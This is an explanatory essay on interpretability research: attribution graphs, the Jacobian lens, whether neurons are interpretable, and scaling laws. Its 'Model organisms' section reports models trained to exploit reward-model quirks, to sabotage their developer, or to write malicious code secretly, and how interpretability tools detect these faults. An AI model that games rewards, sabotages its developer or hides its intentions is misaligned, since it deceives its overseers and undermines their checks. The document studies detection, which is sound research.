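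Swapping is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense because it changes one thing and leaves other causes alone. But the result applies only to the kinds of prompt researchers compared, and it can depend on how they corrupted the prompt. Some researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower" instead of naming another landmark. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on the language model GPT-2 XL to find the layers involved in recalling facts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak barely stood out when they replaced the name. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

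### Comparing networks and watching them develop

Researchers can compare models as anatomists compare species, by looking for parts they share. Olah and colleagues examined four image networks with different designs and found curve detectors in all of them, along with neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other. They called this evidence anecdotal because it covered only a couple of simple features. Comparing networks properly takes a lot of work, since two neurons can respond to the same photographs for different reasons. For example, a fur detector and a detector of dogs' bodies will usually be active together. Olah and colleagues wrote that if networks turned out to share little, researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

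In 2024, Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, a separate network that represents the activations of two language models using one shared list of features. Researchers can use it to see which features both models have and which only one has. They can also compare a model before and after a round of training.

Just as developmental biologists follow an embryo as it grows, researchers can follow a network through training by saving copies of its weights and examining each one. Freeborn's network for adding numbers, for example, got most unfamiliar sums wrong until late in training, which the final copy alone would not reveal. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers reported a sudden change during the training of language models, which they connected to induction heads, parts that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Researchers can also restart training from any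 saved copy, which biologists cannot do with an embryo.

### The case for combining methods

Each of these methods answers a narrow question. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should coordinate them, as life scientists do. They assume that people will learn more about a sufficiently complex AI system by investigating it as an organism than by treating it merely as a technical product. They contrast this coordinated approach with the common practice of building a separate tool for each purpose. One such tool, LIME, estimates which parts of an input most influenced a particular decision. That may help someone judge the decision, but it does not show how the system will respond to an unfamiliar input.

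In the strategy they recommend, researchers break a behaviour down into sub-tasks (decomposition), work out which part of the system performs each one (localisation), and rebuild the mechanism to see whether it behaves as before (recomposition). Their main example is the later work on the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Olah's group traced the connections back through five layers and about 50,000 weights. Simple edge detectors fed line detectors and rough curve detectors, which fed the full curve detectors. One of the researchers then set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did, which would be unlikely if their account of the mechanism were mistaken.

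Kästner and Crook claim that understanding a model's internal workings gives better prediction and control, including for new inputs. One of their examples is the image model CLIP, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which made it easy to predict how the model would react to other labels. This supports the claim about prediction. For control, Kästner and Crook rely mainly on other people's studies, and the curve circuit is a small part of an image network from 2014. They accept that their approach may take far more time and labour than running a single tool.

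### Tracing one answer through a language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, combined several of these methods to study Anthropic's commercial chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024). The model completed one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have derived the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

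To find out, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features contributed to the answer and how they affected one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, researchers first train a second network to reproduce the neurons' outputs using features, only a few of which are active at once. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. In a smaller test model, replacing the neurons with this second network produced the same next word as the original for only half of the test prompts.

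The researchers then fit the substitute to the single prompt they want to explain. They add its errors as separate terms, which nobody can interpret, so that its activations match the original's exactly. They also hold the model's attention fixed. Attention is how a language model moves information from one place in the text to another, and the graph does not explain why the model moved it.

With these things fixed, the direct effect A of one feature on another is a simple product,

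A = a × w

where a is the activation of the earlier feature and w is the strength of its connection to the later one. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 1.5, and all such contributions add up to the later feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes those that matter least. It typically cuts the number of features to a tenth, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. Finally, people read passages of text in which each remaining feature is active, give it a name and group similar features together.

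In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas raised the activation of features for Texas. The Texas features, together with features for "capital", raised the activation of features for saying "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from the Dallas features to the "Austin" features, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route.

The graph described the substitute, so it was only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. They then asked the model the same question about Oakland and noted which features represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model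 answered "Sacramento".

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer, so the relation between the state the model represents and the capital it names is invariant under at least this intervention. Lindsey and colleagues made similar swaps with other places. For some that were not American states, they needed stronger activation to change the answer, so the relation may be weaker outside the cases it usually covers.

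When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected it to choose each rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different second line that ended in "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement of a method they built, not a measured success rate. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas experiment is good evidence that one model reasoned in two steps on one prompt, but it doesn't show how often models do so.

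### Model organisms

When researchers find nothing alarming inside a model, they need to know whether their methods would have revealed a fault if there had been one. To test this, they train models to have a known fault, much as medical researchers test treatments on mice bred to have a known disease. They call these models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology.

Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit supposed quirks in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One quirk was a bias towards recipes containing chocolate. When they asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". They found features for these quirks that were active in every conversation with a user, even where no quirk was relevant. When they suppressed those features, the model recommended vegetables. Yet most of the influence towards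 chocolate came through connections that did not involve those features. Training had apparently created the fault in two places, which the successful suppression alone would not have revealed.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks can catch a model trained to openly sabotage the company. This is limited evidence that the checks would catch faults a model conceals. A fault that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

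### The Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs require a large second network and hours of interpretation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a newer tool that needs fewer resources, the Jacobian lens. It produces a list of words for any point in a model's calculation.

At each position in the text, a language model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds to those numbers. After the final layer, the model converts the list into a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. An older tool, the logit lens, applies this conversion to the list at an earlier layer. It works poorly in early layers because they represent information differently from the final layer. The Jacobian lens first translates the earlier list into the form the final layer uses.

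To make the translation, the researchers measure how much each number in the final list changes when they slightly change each number in the earlier one. If raising an earlier number by 0.01 raises a final number by 0.02, the rate for that pair is 2. A table of such rates is called a Jacobian. They average the tables over many positions and 1,000 samples of text, and include effects on later positions as well as the current one:

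J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the list at the chosen layer, h_final is the list after the last layer, "norm" rescales the result, W is the model's own conversion into word scores, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The top words are those that h tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts. Averaging removes effects specific to one text.

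One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers.

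They repeated the exchange on 50 two-step questions. The expected new answer ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a separate test, they applied the same exchange to different questions about a country, month, animal or number, and it succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Failures were most common where the original concept was weak in the readings, so researchers can partly predict when an exchange will work.

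Researchers can also use the lens to compare models. After a language model was trained to be an assistant, the readings included words for the assistant's reactions, such as safety concerns, while the model was still processing the user's message. In a model organism trained to write malicious code, the readings included "secretly" and "trick".

The lens covers only concepts that a single word or word fragment can name, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside researcher invited by Anthropic replicated the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and report others falsely. The title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports a less favourable result on a much older and smaller model. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde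 and Lindsey (2026) have since reduced the noise by sorting activations into groups and calculating a separate table for each. The new version revealed intermediate steps more reliably in their preliminary tests.

Even a correct reading does not show that the model is using the concept for its current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When they asked the model to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. "Spanish" also appeared in the readings when they asked the model to continue the passage, but it kept writing in Spanish despite the swap.

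## Do neural networks have natural parts that people can describe?

Before researchers can record, ablate or swap activations, they have to choose which parts of the network to work on. Chemists have atoms and biologists have cells, but people who study neural networks still disagree about the basic unit. The neuron is the obvious candidate, because nobody has to train a second network to find it. For several years most researchers thought it unsuitable, since many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, one of the people who first made that case argued that it was mistaken.

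The choice also affects control. A developer who suppresses a neuron with one function can expect one kind of change, but if the neuron has five unrelated functions, suppressing it may disturb four that the developer did not mean to change.

### Neurons with several apparent meanings

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated. Their standard example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Not every neuron is like this. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 follow-up to *Zoom In*, concluded that if the network's curve neurons have a second function, it must be rare.

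Researchers observed this before it had a name. According to the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns for each neuron they examined in a small language model.

The most discouraging results came in 2023. Anthropic's researchers studied a single-layer language model and concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". They scored neurons for intelligibility on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used one language model to write descriptions of another's neurons. By the project's loosest measure,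 about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

### The superposition hypothesis

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why this would be useful. With one concept per neuron, a network of 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 concepts, very few for a system that handles everything people write about. It could represent many more if each concept were a pattern across several neurons.

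Two neurons, for example, can hold five features. Treat the two activations as coordinates on a flat surface, and give each feature its own direction, with the five directions spaced 72 degrees apart like the points of a star. (For simplicity, activations can be negative here.) The rest of the network can read a feature's strength by measuring how far the point lies in that feature's direction:

reading = x × cos θ + y × sin θ

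where x and y are the two activations and θ is the feature's angle. With features A to E in order around the circle, the readings are:

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If later neurons ignore readings below 0.5, they correctly detect only A in the first case, but in the second they detect only B, which is not there. Overlapping therefore helps only if features seldom occur together, as with most pairs of topics in ordinary text. A researcher who looked only at the second neuron would see it respond strongly to B (0.95) and fairly strongly to C (0.59), and might call it polysemantic. Under this hypothesis, B and C share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other, so what a neuron responds to reveals little about how the network organises its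 knowledge.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose it has two neurons and two features. One feature activates both neurons equally, while the other raises the first neuron's activation and lowers the second's by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because it tracks a single concept that the researcher doesn't know. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little physics studying a part of a model that tracks entropy. The part becomes more active when a system warms up and when two gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that it has two unrelated meanings.

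### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, researchers have to separate them before they can study them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. It has two steps:

f = ReLU(E × x + b)

x̂ = D × f + c

Here x is the list of activations from one layer and f is the longer list of feature strengths. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x from the features. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following total as small as possible:

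(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises using many features. The researcher sets the balance between them by choosing λ. Afterwards, people or other AI models name the features, as they do for an attribution graph.

The penalty separates overlapping features. In the two-neuron example, feature B produces the activations 0.31 and 0.95. An autoencoder could rebuild these with two features that each copy one neuron, for a penalty of (0.31 + 0.95)λ = 1.26λ. With a single feature that points in B's direction, the penalty is only λ. Over many examples, training therefore pushes the autoencoder towards the five original directions, provided they exist.

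In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders on as many as five billion activations from the network's early layers. The autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features, and also found curve detectors for which nobody had identified a neuron. This suggests that autoencoders can recover real structure. But autoencoders are only approximate, and in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best of the time into a language model made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that autoencoders can also yield plausible features for a network with random weights.

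### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata published an essay arguing that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition, and that most neurons can be understood as they are. He had co-written *Zoom In*, which presented that evidence. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that gains if people believe models are understandable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work. This is a good reason to want people outside the company to test the claims, though it doesn't make the claims false.

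The essay reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. The Chinese technology site Leiphone, in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata's team reached this view. InceptionV1 learned from photographs that included many cats and dogs, so feature visualisation tended to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron detected. The team kept its generated images close to patterns of activation that real photographs produce, and also looked for images that lowered the neuron's value as far as possible. Foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activated the neuron, while balls, wheels and round faces suppressed it.

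The V-shape account is better evidence than a clever label for both cats and cars, because it also covers images that nobody would have predicted from either old label. But people can find something in common between almost any two objects if they try hard enough, so the account still has to succeed on images that nobody used to develop it before it counts as a discovery.

*Zoom In* also showed a car feature apparently spreading into a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later use. Cammarata writes that he never saw another circuit like it, and that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which helps the network recognise both cars and dogs.

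### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining puzzling neurons to what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it comes to detect things related to what it first detected, then things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Leiphone describes an image neuron that started with yellow rapeseed flowers and spread to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

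Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions. In superposition, a network overlaps features simply because they do not interfere, so the things that share a neuron need not be linked by any path. If neurons instead grow by extension, as recursive generalization proposes, copies of the weights saved during training should show each new meaning appearing next to an existing one. Cammarata says he has found this pattern everywhere he has looked.

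Even if he is right, a neuron's history may be more useful for explaining it than for predicting it. Someone who knew about the rapeseed and the yellow objects would hardly have guessed broccoli. Similarly, biologists can often use evolution to explain why an animal has a certain bone, but could not have predicted it. A developer who suppressed the "iy" neuron to change how the model handles one spelling would also affect what it does with "do it yourself", and would not expect that without knowing about the offshoot.

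### Retraining the old network

The last layer of InceptionV1 was notorious for having almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the network's design, which made it hard for deep layers to learn. He retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had since developed to improve learning, but kept its size and training data the same. He now finds 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easily interpretable.

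The number of neurons and the data stayed the same, so a shortage of neurons cannot be the whole reason the original was so confusing. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had broader concepts but did not mix unrelated things. For example, they had one neuron for all cars, while larger networks had separate neurons for many types of car. Leiphone reports that in the most extreme test, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one of them covered curves and loops that had previously been split by angle across ten neurons.

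These are the strongest results in the essay, but they are weaker evidence against superposition in language models than they may appear. Overlapping works only for features that rarely occur together, and an ordinary photograph contains curves, edges and circles all at once. A network with only ten neurons for such common features can be expected to merge similar ones whether or not the hypothesis is true. A fairer test would use rare features, such as the thousands of people, places and products that a language model has learned about but that rarely appear in the same sentence.

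### The audit of a language model

Cammarata's claim about language models rests on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The audits counted "neuron poles" instead of neurons, because a neuron in such a model can be strongly active in two directions. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u

where g and u are two different weighted sums of its inputs. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so g works as a gate. With g = 4, the activation is about 11.8 if u is 3 and about −11.8 if u is −3. With g = −4 it is close to zero either way. The positive and negative poles can respond to different things, and the neuron adds opposite contributions to the model's calculation.

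Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. He estimates that another 7% have two related jobs and that 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

The 1.7% and 90% results, three years apart, are not directly comparable because the models are different, the tools are better and the standard has changed. In 2023 the OpenAI project tested whether a short description predicted a neuron's activations, whereas the new audit checks whether the things that activate a pole belong together. The answer depends on what counts as one thing and on how far down the list of weaker activations the auditor goes. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, responds weakly to MAGA hats. Cammarata discusses these difficulties and advises readers not to rely too heavily on any single score.

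Some neurons seemed to have extra functions only because the auditors had made errors. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated triggers until the team realised that it was often active just before the word "boat". They had missed this because their tool examined only the text before each activation.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what a neuron adds to the model's calculation as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct added the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs alone make it look like a textbook case of polysemanticity, but it had one describable output, which an automatic description of its inputs never mentioned.

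A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This result, from another company's programme, supports the view that neurons are more orderly than they looked in 2023. The claim is narrower than Cammarata's because it allows a neuron to add unrelated concepts at different times.

### The companion study

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a November study from Goodfire that Cammarata co-wrote, reports the fullest measurements. The study examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a component called a router sends each word or word fragment to only a few of them, so most of the model's neurons are idle at any moment.

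They first tested how many of the working neurons matter. For each word or fragment, they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Researchers who want to explain a particular output can therefore start with a small minority of neurons. But the test doesn't show whether people can understand those neurons, and a few important neurons could be just as baffling as many. The 2.9% rise may also not be trivial, because, as Bushnaq notes, the same increase in loss is a much greater setback for a good model than for a poor one. An average over ordinary text could also hide serious damage to a rare ability.

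inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models. The group is pseudonymous and this was its first post on the forum LessWrong, but it describes a definite measurement that others can check. Goodfire had left untouched one expert that processes every word. When the group included that expert, Goodfire's procedure kept about 18% of the working neurons, instead of 7.8%. By ranking all the neurons together, the group could reduce this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

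Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed for each word or fragment, again allowing a 2.9% rise in loss, grew in all four families of ordinary models (those without separate experts):

| Model family | Weights in smallest and largest model | Neurons needed |
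|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The main finding still holds, but in a weaker form. Most neurons can be ignored at any moment, but a full account of how the largest Gemma model produced one word might still have to include 286,000 neurons.

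Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" by function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far larger effects than the others. They found exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and they acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. In one test, a second AI model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy because random text seldom mentions Colorado, so the model could usually pick the right passage even from a poor description such as "American places". It would be much harder to choose between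 a passage about Colorado and one about Utah, or to predict when the neuron is inactive even though the text mentions Colorado.

The problem is worse when a description is used as an alarm for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose the neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it is active. In a million passages, the judge will correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 in which the neuron is active and wrongly flag 49,950 others, so fewer than 2% of the alarms will be correct.

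The simulation test is more demanding because the description has to be good enough to predict how strongly a neuron is active as well as when, and the test measures the effect on the model's own performance. The researchers ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then filled in activations that a model had guessed word by word from the description. This reversed 73% of the reversible damage. But the result applies to strong activations, and it doesn't show how errors would accumulate if someone simulated thousands of neurons together.

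In the third test, AI models used the descriptions to write new text, and some of it activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion words and word fragments. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what activates the neurons most. But like feature visualisation, the test cannot rule out a second, rarer trigger.

### The critics' objections

The essay drew a lot of praise and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it does nothing to make the underlying problems easier. The companion study, published three weeks later, partly answers the first criticism with measurements. Whether the second criticism holds depends on what researchers can do with neurons they have described.

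Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that he thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Nanda's team had already announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it was giving up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks to work on specific problems instead. A team with that aim has less need to know whether neurons or autoencoder features are the natural units, as long as one of them helps solve the problem.

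Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, objected that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. There is no agreed way to measure such a share, so the figure is best read as a way to express how much remains unknown. It is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata was counting neurons whose main job someone can name, while Hilton was talking about how much of a model's working anyone can explain.

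Another objection is that researchers test their descriptions on text that is too easy. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that people want to look inside models mainly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on ordinary text proves little. An explanation should tell a researcher more than they would learn by reading the prompt. The author suggests harder material, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, odd strings that make models malfunction, the documents companies use to shape a model's character, and prompts written to get round its safety training.

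This is probably the most important of the objections. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the explanation of a neuron changed depending on the collection of text used. A description that holds for encyclopedia articles but fails for malicious prompts would be the least useful kind of partial regularity for safety. Goodfire could answer this objection by running the tests.

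### Why describing every neuron would not explain the network

Even if every neuron in a model had a single job and an accurate description, researchers would still not know how the model behaves, because that depends on how the neurons combine. For example, one neuron might have an activation of 1 when a user asks for a drug dose and 0 otherwise, and another might have an activation of 1 when the user is a nurse and 0 otherwise. A third neuron multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, and the model refuses if the total is above 0.5. Changing the weights changes what the model refuses, but the descriptions of the first two neurons stay the same. With weights of 1 and −1, the model refuses dose requests from everyone except nurses. With weights of 1 and 1, it refuses all dose requests and anything a nurse asks.

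The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for one word form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs probably have no important joint effect, but a list of neuron descriptions does not show which ones do. The list also leaves out attention, which is not made of neurons.

Even a simple fact usually involves many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that no single neuron controlled a fact, and that they generally had to change a large number of neurons before a model got the fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could make sense of them.

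According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question, and says that some readers have taken his claims too far. He hopes that AI agents will do much of the tracing and testing of circuits, but the agents would first need to know what to look for. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that researchers lack a clear account of what a circuit is, and therefore can't say where one ends and another begins. Researchers could study the curve detectors in InceptionV1 without such an account because the neurons had obvious functions and formed a well-defined group.

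## Are there quantitative laws of learning, and what can they predict?

Researchers cannot yet explain how a model's neurons combine, but they can measure how well the whole model predicts text. These measurements have led to scaling laws, the closest thing the study of neural networks has to a law of physics. Developers use them to estimate a model's loss before training it, even if it will be much larger than any model they have measured. Predicting what that model will be able to do is far harder.

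### Loss and perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a language model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers look up the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after reading "I really like", do the same for the other tokens (words or word fragments), and average the negative logarithms:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

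perplexity = e^L

Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, so the loss is their average, 1.54, and the perplexity is about 4.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, but no model can do this with ordinary text, because most sentences could continue in several ways.

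A scaling law also depends on the kind of text used to measure loss. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures perplexity on many kinds of writing, included three models trained only on pages collected from the web. Their perplexity was high on some other sources and did not always fall steadily during training.

### The Chinchilla formula

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, reported that loss falls smoothly as developers increase a model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. They advised spending most of any extra computing power on larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the results:

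L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss due to limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data,

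L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,868 + 410.7/2,517 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

DeepMind trained a model of this size, called Chinchilla. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had used about as much computing power, but it had four times as many weights and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests.

The exponents are small, so each improvement takes more resources than the last. Halving the third term takes about 12 times as much data. Developers can still plan for this if they know in advance how much they will need. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

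A scaling law is invariant under some interventions, in Woodward's sense. A developer who doubles the training data gets roughly the loss that the formula predicts, so the law gives control over loss. The law holds for models with similar architectures, data and learning rules.

### What a faulty fit revealed

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI tried to reproduce the formula. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they read the points off a graph in the original study and fitted the formula again. The published constants did not fit these points well. DeepMind's margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. DeepMind's researchers traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early.

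Epoch AI's constants were E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The two versions give these results for Chinchilla:

| | DeepMind's constants | Epoch AI's constants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that would always remain | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best use of the same computing power | 32 billion weights, 3.0 trillion tokens | 73 billion weights, 1.3 trillion tokens |

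The last row assumes that training compute is proportional to N × D. The totals differ by less than 2%, but the effect of the data shortage differs by a factor of two between the two versions, and they lead to very different choices of model. A formula can therefore predict the total accurately while getting its parts wrong, and a developer who relies on the separate terms may waste a lot of money. DeepMind avoided this mistake because it had also used two other methods, whose results pointed to a model like Chinchilla and agree with Epoch AI's constants.

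The constants E, A and B are also less fundamental than those of physics, such as the gravitational constant, which is the same in every laboratory. They depend on the text, how a developer divides it into tokens, and the training method.

### From loss to abilities

We could predict a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

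Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability 0.5, it will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 0.8 it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 0.95, 60% of the time. Accuracy on each token improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under just two scoring methods, one of which gave credit only for exact answers.

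This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A nurse needs every digit of a dose to be right, and a hacker's program either works or fails. To predict success on such tasks from steady progress, a developer has to know which underlying quantity to measure and how high it must rise.

A model's loss predicts its performance better than its size does. Du (2024) compared models on 12 sets of tasks and found that models with the same loss tended to perform alike, regardless of their size or amount of training data. But on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The study found these thresholds by testing models that had already passed them, and nobody has a formula that predicts the threshold for an ability no model has yet shown.

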